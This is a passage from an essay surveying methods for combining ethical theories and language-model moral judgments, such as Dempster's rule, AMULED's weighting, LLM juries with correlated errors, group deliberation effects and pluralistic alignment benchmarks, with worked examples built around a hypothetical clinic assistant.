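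The rule also has a famous counterexample, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the version in *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Each doctor gives the other's preferred diagnosis zero, so the products for meningitis and concussion are both zero. Only the tumour's product, 0.01 × 0.01, is left, and rescaling turns it into 1, so the combined result is certainty in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

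In the clinic, suppose a language model representing consequentialism assigns 0.99 to Tell and 0.01 to Publish, while one representing duty assigns 0.99 to Silent and 0.01 to Publish. Dempster's rule then makes the assistant certain that it should post the patient's test result online. The result is the same if each model assigns 0.6 to its preferred option and 0.4 to Publish, because the rule eliminates any option that either model scores at zero. In a similar example with 0.9 and 0.1, *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* lists three other rules that give the shared option only 1 per cent and don't assign the rest of the belief to any single option.

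Defenders of the rule can answer this objection well when the rule combines evidence about facts, but not when it combines ethical theories. If the first doctor really has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. *Zadeh Example* shows that the rule gives a realistic answer if the problem is set up differently. *DSmT* discusses a similar defence by Rolf Haenni, but objects that he changed the problem instead of solving it. The defence fails for ethical theories because a zero for Silent under the consequentialist theory means that silence is a bad choice, not that it is impossible.

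### What happens to the dissenting theory

AMULED doesn't apply Dempster's rule directly to the five sets of beliefs. It first reweights and averages them, using a method that Fuyuan Xiao designed for conflicting sensors. The appendix to Dubey and colleagues' paper gives the steps. For each standpoint, the program measures how far its beliefs diverge from those of each other standpoint and takes the average, *D*ᵢ. It also calculates the entropy *H*ᵢ of the standpoint's beliefs, which is zero when all the belief is on one action and rises as the belief spreads out. The standpoint's weight is proportional to

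e^*H*ᵢ / *D*ᵢ.

The program then forms the weighted average *A* and combines it with *itself* four times by Dempster's rule. Since the rule multiplies, this amounts to raising each averaged belief to the fifth power and rescaling:

*m*(*a*) = *A*(*a*)⁵ / Σ *A*(*b*)⁵.

Averaging first removes Zadeh's anomaly. With two sources, the averages in the clinic version are 0.495 for Tell, 0.495 for Silent and 0.01 for Publish. Combining this average with itself once gives 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting the sources beforehand can't fully fix the rule when the sources still conflict strongly. In AMULED, averaging fixes the problem by removing the zeros.

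The cost falls on whichever standpoint disagrees with the rest. Suppose five theories are each certain about whether to choose Tell or Silent:

| Split | Plain average | Plain average, fifth power | AMULED's weighted average | AMULED's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60 / 40 | 88 / 12 | 69 / 31 | 98 / 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 80 / 20 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 94 / 6 | 99.9999 / 0.0001 |

In the first row, each majority theory differs from two of the other four, and each minority theory differs from three. Dividing by the average divergence changes the ratio of the two sides' total weights from 3:2 to 9:4, and raising that to the fifth power makes it about 58:1. When four theories agree and one differs, the one that differs has a fifth of the votes but ends up with about a millionth of the final belief.

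This is reasonable for sensors. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, and five independent readings that each favour one answer by 60 to 40 justify 88 per cent confidence in that answer. With ethical theories, however, a 60 to 40 split may accurately describe the disagreement, and there is no new evidence to justify turning it into 98 to 2.

The entropy term makes the problem worse by giving more weight to undecided standpoints. If two standpoints diverge equally from the others, and one is evenly split between two actions while the other is certain, the split one gets at least twice the weight. Suppose four of the clinic's theories give 55 per cent to staying silent and 45 per cent to telling the partner, and a fifth gives 100 per cent to telling. A plain average gives Tell 56 per cent. AMULED's weights reduce the fifth theory's share from 20 per cent to about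 3, so Tell falls to about 47 per cent and Silent wins. The formula most heavily discounts firm objections that come from only one theory, although designers often include a theory to capture such objections.

None of this uses credences. The consequentialist theory has the highest credence of the three, but if the clinic's designers turned each row of the first profile into shares that sum to 1, it would get about a fifth of the weight because the other two theories resemble each other.

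Neither of AMULED's tasks could have revealed this. Dubey and colleagues measured success by the babies comforted or left asleep and the people rescued, goals they chose and which probably appeal to all five standpoints. If care ethics had determined the whole reward, the scores might have been just as good. In fact, the agent trained on care ethics alone came closest to the ideal behaviour with the babies. Researchers could test the fusion rule better, and without a robot, by giving it hand-written beliefs that include a firm objection from one theory and checking the output.

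### Pooling several models under each theory

Using several language models is another way to reduce the errors of a single one. For *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Several language models each read a short summary and scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

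The models' scores are then pooled separately under each theory, so every dilemma has five pooled scores and no overall verdict. This avoids comparing the theories, but anyone who used the scores to choose an act would have to compare them. The models share a scale because they are all prompted to represent a wide range of people and estimate how likely the public is to see the behaviour as moral, so even the deontology score is partly a guess about public opinion.

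To weight the models, Yuan and colleagues assume that each case has a hidden true label, acceptable or not, and that each model's scores cluster around one average when the label is "acceptable" and around another when it isn't. If *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the probability densities of a model's score under the two labels, the pooled probability that the behaviour is acceptable is

γ = Π *f*₁ / (Π *f*₁ + Π *f*₀),

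where each product runs over all the models. The program guesses the averages and spreads, calculates γ for every case, uses those results to improve the guesses, and repeats until they stop changing.

Models whose scores clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour get more influence. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.66 for acceptable behaviour and 0.42 for unacceptable behaviour, while those of Llama2-13B, an older open model, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Given these averages and the fitted spreads, a typical approving score from GPT-4o-mini multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by nearly 5, and one from Llama2-13B by about 1.3.

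The calculation is circular, because reliability means agreement with a consensus that the reliable models mostly determine. Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for coherence and don't claim to find the correct answer. They tested how the method handles noise by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. When they took an unweighted average of the scores, the random model agreed with the result more closely than any of the four real models did, because its extreme answers outweighed their moderate ones. When they used the reliability weights, the random model had almost no effect.

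This test could expose one kind of aggregation failure, but not the mistreatment of a coherent minority. Noise only lowers a model's influence. If a model consistently scored acts the opposite way from the others, the program would learn to count its high scores as evidence that an act is unacceptable.

Yuan and colleagues also retrained Llama2-13B, the model that agreed least with the consensus. They changed only its internal representation of words such as "deontology" and a small added output layer. Its agreement with the consensus, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 37.7 to 59.0 for deontology and from 41.6 to 49.8 for utilitarianism. The researchers take this as a sign that the consensus contains real moral knowledge, but it could mean only that the consensus is regular enough to learn.

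Some of the original disagreement came from counting neutral answers, those scored exactly 0.5, as "immoral", which made neutrality look like a misunderstanding of the theory. Counting them as "acceptable" instead raised Llama2-13B's agreement on deontology before any retraining from 37.7 to 56.6.

When all the models came from the Llama family, retraining the weakest one made its agreement slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues see this as a strength because the method doesn't invent a consensus where none exists. But the method still gives every case a pooled score, so a user would have to try the retraining, or check the fitted averages and spreads, to learn that the consensus was weak.

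Across 400 cases, the pooled verdicts matched people's 56 per cent of the time for deontology and 61 per cent for utilitarianism, not much better than guessing between two labels. In the cases people found clearest, the figures were 68 and 78 per cent. In three of ten published example cases, a group of Asian annotators and a group of European annotators gave opposite verdicts under both theories, so no single pooled score could have matched both groups.

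### Naming the theory behind a judgment

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, use ethical theories to describe moral judgments, not to make them. Their program matches an account of a decision to the best-fitting of 15 kinds of ethical theory, such as rule utilitarianism, Kantian duty or Stoic virtue. They assembled 450 cases, 30 for each kind. Most came from online forums, and where they couldn't find enough, they generated more with the language model DeepSeek.

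DeepSeek V3 also divides one point between consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology for each case. The researchers treat its answers as correct because it agreed with human annotators more than the other models they tried. The program combines these shares with numerical representations of the text and facts about the case, such as the severity of the consequences. Three standard classifiers each make a prediction, and a fourth learns how to combine the predictions.

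The program identified the right kind of theory 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy was 85.6 per cent without DeepSeek's shares and 77.8 per cent with the text alone. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test set had 90 cases. If so, including the shares added three correct answers.

High accuracy here means that the program can identify what a piece of moral reasoning sounds like. It doesn't show which act to choose when theories conflict. Aijaz and colleagues state that their system doesn't resolve conflicts and only assigns the best-fitting label. Since no act depends on the output, their benchmark can't detect an aggregation failure.

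The program produces a probability for every theory, so a minority view could remain visible. But the researchers sharpen these probabilities with a "temperature" of 0.6, which means raising each one to the power 1/0.6 and rescaling. A 60 to 40 split becomes 66 to 34. Across the cases, this cut the average entropy, their measure of moral ambiguity, from 1.66 to 0.61. The ranking of the theories stays the same, but the cases look much less ambiguous without any new information about them. One use the researchers suggest is sending uncertain cases to a person, and sharper probabilities would leave fewer cases above a fixed uncertainty threshold.

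### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

Kolker and colleagues' planner doesn't need a common scale. Stakeholders rank the theories, and ties are allowed. The planner then compares whole plans by checking whether any of the ways each might turn out would give grounds for regret. A plan gives grounds for regret under a theory if, by that theory's standards, another plan was expected to do better and could have led to a better outcome. Kolker and colleagues call each such objection an attack. A higher-ranked theory blocks an attack if it favours the plan under criticism.

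The planner adds up the attacks, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

N(π) = Σ P(*h*) × (number of attacks on *h*),

where π is a plan and *h* is one way it could turn out. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call its non-acceptability.

The test case was a standard dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each ten-minute period, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance. The next delivery is 200 minutes away. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's.

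| Ranking | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

In the last row, two of the three theories oppose stealing, but Hal steals anyway. Waiting almost certainly kills him, so the objection to waiting applies to nearly every outcome of that plan. The ban doesn't change the decision, but it raises the score, so the designers can see that the choice has become harder to defend. None of the other systems reports its overruled theories in this way.

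A lower-ranked theory gets much less protection. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal must wait however small the risk to Carla, and if Hal's ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to her. Ranking the theories avoids choosing an exchange rate between them, but it amounts to an extreme one, because it treats every difference on the higher theory as larger than every difference on the lower one.

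The counting problem returns when theories share a rank. Suppose the clinic can only tell the partner or stay silent, the outcomes are certain, and the consequentialist and duty-based theories have the same rank. Each act faces one attack, so they tie. If the designers list two versions of consequentialism that agree about this case, silence faces two attacks and telling faces one, so the assistant tells. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by multiplying votes by credence, but the planner has no credences to divide between the versions.

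Kolker and colleagues judge their results against intuition, and they vary the ranking to see how the plan changes. Varying the ranking could expose a failure of this kind if they also varied how finely they divide the theories. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time. The method would be hard to test on a much larger problem, because the number of ways a plan can turn out may grow exponentially with its length. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

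## Juries and deliberating groups of language models

A jury of language models pools verdicts from several models, or from one model in several roles. The usual argument for doing this is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, each juror has the same chance *p* of finding it, and the jurors' errors are independent. With an odd number of jurors *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

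Σ C(*n*, *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*),

where the sum runs over every possible majority *m*, and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* jurors out of *n*. The theorem says that if *p* is above one half, this chance keeps rising as the jury grows and approaches certainty. Three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. A majority of nine such jurors is right 90 per cent of the time. The arithmetic also works in reverse. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 per cent of the time.

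Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose 30 per cent of the questions contain a trap. On those, each juror has a 35 per cent chance of being right, and on the others an 85 per cent chance. Each juror is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the jurors now tend to fail together:

| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
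| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 72% |
| Very many | 100% | 70% |

Beyond a certain size, adding jurors makes this jury worse, because its majority becomes more reliably wrong on the trap questions. A very large jury is no better than one juror. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* jurors whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are roughly equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent jurors. Even though ρ is only 0.25 here, nine jurors are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a jury of any size is equivalent to no more than about four.

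### Whether there is an answer to find

The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is easier to accept for a medical scan than for whether the clinic's assistant should break a confidence. Moral realists think moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so on their view the theorem could apply. If moral judgments only express attitudes, the jury has no correct answer to find. A relativist could use a jury to estimate what a particular society believes, but that is a different question from whether the assistant should break the confidence.

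Even if moral questions have correct answers, as realists believe, nobody has a list of those answers to check jurors against, so designers can't tell whether their jurors are right more than half the time. If most jurors share a moral blind spot, as people in slave-owning societies often did, a bigger jury will be wrong more consistently.

The evidence on competence is indirect. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), 590 people compared answers that six language models and members of the public gave to 12 published moral vignettes. They judged the answers on five skills, such as spotting the morally relevant features and noticing what information was missing. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of them, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each vignette. But several models were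 significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features in new scenarios that buried them among irrelevant details. A conversation at a clinic is probably more like these new scenarios.

If the aim is to give people a say, a jury could still be useful as a fair sample of views. Its verdicts should then have roughly the same distribution as people's, and researchers can measure whether they do.

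### Three ways to build a jury

The most common design is a panel of different models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an influential version from 2024, in which Pat Verga and colleagues replaced one large judge with several smaller models from different families. The panel's pooled scores matched human judgments better than the large model's did, at a seventh of the cost. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to grade other models' diagnoses. The researchers averaged the three scores. Because the jury was consistently stricter than human experts, they then calibrated the average against 300 scores from expert panels. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects and weights the jurors separately for each item.

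Another design gives one model several ethical roles, as AMULED does with its five standpoints. *OMIT the Action* (2026) presents moral scenarios to five philosophical personas. The utilitarian persona must reason strictly from Bentham's greatest-happiness principle and may not use duties or relationships as primary reasons. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) simulates a hospital ethics committee by having such roles debate medical dilemmas, and examines how the choice of members changes the outcome.

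Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, simulates particular people instead of theories. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a large dataset would label a comment. A designer then specifies a jury, such as one with half its members from groups that often suffer online abuse. The system draws matching annotators, predicts their verdicts and pools them. When practitioners chose their own juries for judging toxic comments, 14 per cent of the verdicts changed. The clinic could use the same method with simulated patients and partners. The two groups would probably disagree about Tell, and the designer would have to decide openly how many seats each gets.

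### The same mistakes from different companies

Designers usually choose models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and the other 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a jury less reliable whatever their cause.

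Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A designer who picks the most accurate model from each company may therefore get jurors that make the same errors.

Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models graded answers on seven sets of ordered ratings, and on all seven they agreed with one another more than with the reference grades.

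*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the most direct test of a jury. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 items on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers. For the first three tasks, the correct answer is the one most of 100 people gave.

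| Task | Panel of nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Had their errors been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped.

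A model that departs from the majority of 100 people on an ambiguous sentence may not have made an error, but Kohli found nearly as much correlation on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The models are no longer current, but the finding that better models share more errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

These results are consistent with the 2024 panel's success. The average model in Kohli's test got 67.5 per cent of the MNLI items right, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points. It did not meaningfully outperform its best member, but designers need the correct answers to identify that member. They don't have those answers for moral questions, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, though much weaker protection than the theorem implies.

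### Thirty-two models as a sample of people

Correlated models also make a poor sample of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the spread of 32 models' answers with the spread of human answers to the same items, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have matched the human spread equally well. On the same three language tasks, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The task closest to a moral question used 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. On that task, a different panel of 32 models was equivalent to 1.5 people.

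A large panel of models can estimate people's views about as accurately as one or two randomly chosen people. Suppose 60 per cent of people want the clinic's assistant to warn the partner and 40 per cent want it to stay silent. If every model gives the more common answer, the panel splits 100 to 0 however many models it has, and its squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. One randomly chosen person also gives a split of 100 to 0, but sometimes for the minority answer, so the expected squared error is 0.48. The expected squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to its size, so the panel is as accurate as a random sample of 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5 people.

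Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the spread of the panels' answers came closer to the spread of human answers. But they chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure the improvement, so it may be smaller on new questions.

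### Groups that talk become more utilitarian

Jurors who discuss a case before voting lose their independence but may correct one another's mistakes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) studied how discussion affects the moral judgments of six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma and rated how acceptable an act was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model were told to work towards a consensus, discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each gave a private rating.

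The dilemmas came from psychological research. Some are personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and others are impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. On the personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a model on its own had a 30 per cent chance of rating an act 5 or higher, for example, the chance after discussion would be about 44 per cent. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. Discussion did not significantly change ratings on the impersonal dilemmas.

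All six models shifted in the same direction. The odds rose most for Gemma 3, about fivefold, and least for GPT-4.1, about 1.8-fold and only in groups of three. A clinic that replaced one model with three copies might therefore breach patients' confidentiality more often for the sake of their partners, even if nobody changed the credences or the rule.

Groups of people shift in the same direction. Psychologists have suggested that being with others reduces stress, that people who feel connected find it easier to agree on a sacrifice, or that discussion draws attention to consequences. A 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues supports the last explanation. It measured concern for consequences, respect for moral rules and preference for doing nothing separately, and only concern for consequences rose in groups.

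Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the same questionnaire. Averaged over all six models, ratings rose only for beneficial acts that broke no rule, as they had for humans. But this effect was barely significant, and individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more accepting of breaking a rule when doing so had the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some choices with the worst results, which is hard to describe as utilitarian.

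Keshmirian and colleagues found that five of the six models became clearly more willing in groups to harm one person for the benefit of others. This greater tolerance of harm fits their data better than their suggestion that some models become more impartial in groups, treating strangers and friends alike. They report a rise in impartiality across all the models together, but the separate estimates for five of the six are negative.

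One published discussion between two copies of a model suggests a simpler cause. The copies consider a parent who must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. The first copy rates the choice 2. The second praises this analysis, adds a consideration and rates it 3. The next ratings are 4, 5, 5 and 5, and each message compliments the one before. Averaging their first ratings would have given a number between 2 and 3, but the pair ended at 5. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families also end up above all their starting points, and that the standard mathematical models of opinion change can't reproduce this.

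Mutual encouragement could make the models more lenient in general, which would look utilitarian when they rate how acceptable a harmful act is. The lack of change on impersonal dilemmas counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking for longer, because the solo models rated each dilemma without six rounds of further text.

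### Agreement that moves away from people

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 self-driving car dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine survey to a group of five models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model voted privately. If the vote wasn't unanimous, the models debated in random order for up to five rounds.

The models agreed unanimously on 36 per cent of the dilemmas before debate and on 95 per cent by the end. But their decisions moved away from those of the survey's human participants. The researchers measured how strongly each of nine attributes, such as whether the potential victims are humans or animals, affected the choice. The average gap between models and people rose from 0.209 for the initial votes to 0.315 for the final decisions.

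Todorov and colleagues call this norm collapse, because graded preferences turned into simple rules such as "always save humans". It was worst on attributes where the models agreed quickly. On age and gender, where they argued more, debate brought them slightly closer to human preferences. The odds of changing its vote were about 27 times as high for a model that began in the minority as for one that began in the majority. The Qwen model started closest to human preferences, often changed its vote, and ended about as far from them as the other models.

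Debate may not be the main cause of the collapse. The study compares the group's decisions with the average of the initial votes, not with a majority vote taken before debate, and majority voting alone turns mild preferences into strong ones. On a scale where 1 means always saving humans over animals and 0 means no preference, the five models started at 1.00, 0.92, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.14. Their average of 0.61 was close to the human figure of about 0.60, while the group's final decisions reached 0.97. A majority vote without debate, with each model voting independently, would have produced about 0.93, so majority voting could account for most of the collapse on this attribute.

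Debate changed the individual models' preferences, which were all nearly the same by the end. Whether that is bad depends on the standard used to judge it. The survey's participants chose without discussing the dilemmas, and nobody knows what they would have chosen after a debate. Todorov and colleagues don't claim that the final decisions were morally worse.

### Who speaks first

Group discussion doesn't always push verdicts in one direction. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about who was at fault. The main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one format the models answered at the same time, then saw each other's answers and could revise their own. In the other they took turns.

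When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of dilemmas, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. It and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time if Claude answered first, but only 40 per cent of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

The order of speaking can therefore affect the verdict, much as the order of comparisons decided which act won in the clinic's voting cycle. It also matters which model changes its verdict, because GPT-4.1 on its own found the person telling the story blameless in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with just over half for the others. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but agreed no more often, and the differences between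 them remained. Each debate ran only once and the models are now old, so these particular differences probably won't last. The effect of the debate format is more important for designers, who often choose a format for convenience.

### What a role represents

Another question about a panel of ethical roles is whether a model told to be a utilitarian judges cases as utilitarianism would. Some evidence suggests that it can. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that models can understand and follow deontology and utilitarianism when the instructions spell out the theory. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models given a general belief in their instructions expressed views on specific topics that matched it 87 per cent of the time.

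Other results suggest that a role may change a model's justifications more than its choices. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested whether models would depart from a stated policy when people would make an exception. The researchers asked GPT-4o and three other models to reason as deontologists, consequentialists or virtue ethicists. The justifications changed to fit each theory, but the models still usually refused to make an exception. Under virtue ethics, for example, GPT-4o justified its refusal in terms of honesty and integrity.

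A model can also be inconsistent within a single role. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models several versions of the same moral problem, to be answered under one ethical theory at a time. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate varied widely with the theory and the scenario, reaching as high as 78 per cent. Some of the contradictions may reflect real differences between the questions, because the versions stressed slightly different moral tensions. Larger models may also do better.

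The voting format can add to the distortion. The personas in *OMIT the Action* must answer yes or no and may not abstain or hedge. When a persona's theory permits both acts, or its verdict depends on a missing fact, the model still has to answer as if the theory favored one act.

A vote among roles loses its meaning if the roles don't represent their theories. Suppose the clinic uses one model in three roles, and each role gives its theory's verdict only 20 per cent of the time and the model's usual verdict the other 80 per cent. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two roles can outvote the third. If the roles vary independently, the model's usual verdict wins at least 89 per cent of the time, whatever the theories imply. Changing the credences makes little difference, because even a role with more than half of the credence would give the model's usual verdict 80 per cent of the time.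 A unanimous vote would look like rare agreement between rival theories, which would normally be a good reason to act, but it might reflect only what this model tends to say.

Designers can check for this by giving the model the same cases without a role, and by including cases where the theories plainly disagree. Few projects seem to test roles so strictly. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which has students discuss ethics with care, deontological and pragmatic characters, relied on pilot participants to report whether the characters stayed consistent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tests models trained on different ethical principles more systematically, by checking whether they would make each of 360 statements. For example, a utilitarian model should reject a statement that endorses strict rules even when following them does more harm. This test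 would detect a model that gets its theory's implications wrong, but not one that endorses the right statements and then decides cases as it would have without the theory.

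## Systems that keep disagreement visible

A jury of language models returns one verdict, so readers may never learn that the jurors disagreed. Researchers in pluralistic alignment build systems that show readers the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate (the Overton window), presents every reasonable answer. A steerable model answers from a chosen viewpoint. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would. A fourth approach is to write one statement that most people can accept.

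Suppose the clinic's patients hold the three rankings from the second profile, in which 40 per cent rank Tell first, 35 per cent Silent and 25 per cent Press. A new patient asks what the clinic should do when someone hides an infection from a partner.

| Approach | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the case for each of the three acts |
| Steerable | Answers from the ethical view the patient has picked |
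| Distributional | Recommends Tell in 40 per cent of such conversations, Silent in 35 and Press in 25 |
| Consensus | Offers a statement such as "patients should get a fair chance to tell their partners first" |

### Several answers at once

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many views a model's answer covers. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a list of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike, and counted a view as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

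The average model covered 39 per cent of the views. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 17 per cent. Pooling the answers of all eight models would have covered only 69 per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Part of the shortfall may come from the rating question. Someone who reads a fair summary of six views might not feel that the answer as a whole represents theirs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to give several perspectives. Its automated judge instead checks whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's own.

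The score also depends on how researchers weight views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on gun control. An answer that covered only the most popular view, held by 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed view, held by 5 per cent, would score 0.33 if all six views had equal weight and 0.66 if each were weighted by its share of participants. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that equal weights let a perspective gain influence when someone splits it in two. My Favourite Theory has the same counting problem.

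Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition from Sorensen's paper, under which a view is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second test depends on how many people would agree, but the definition doesn't state how many are enough.

An answer can sound neutral without covering the range of views. Across seven models, those that people judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views. A plausible explanation is that a bland centrist answer can avoid taking sides while omitting most of the views. The correlation was moderate, however, and seven models is a small sample.

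### Matching the spread of opinion

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the spread of human judgments on real moral dilemmas. They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from a Reddit forum, and had a language model rewrite the posts so that other models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

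The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models, which were OpenAI's, and 22 points for a council that drew its verdicts from several models. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the council. A model that ignored an even split and always gave the same verdict would be 50 points off, and these gaps were more than half that size.

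The models also cited a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82 per cent of all the values they cited, compared with 35 per cent for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and under 6 per cent of people's.

To widen the range of values that models reason from, Russo and colleagues prompted them with sets of values drawn at random, weighted by how often people cite each value on a given topic. They report that this improved alignment with human judgments by 64 per cent. But Reddit commenters aren't a sample of any population a clinic serves, and the models are now old.

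Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, change the training instead of the prompt. In place of a single reward model, they fit several, each with a weight, and aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for any two answers, the reward models that prefer the first have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In symbols, they minimise the average of

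(*p̂*(*y*, *z*) − *p*(*y*, *z*))²,

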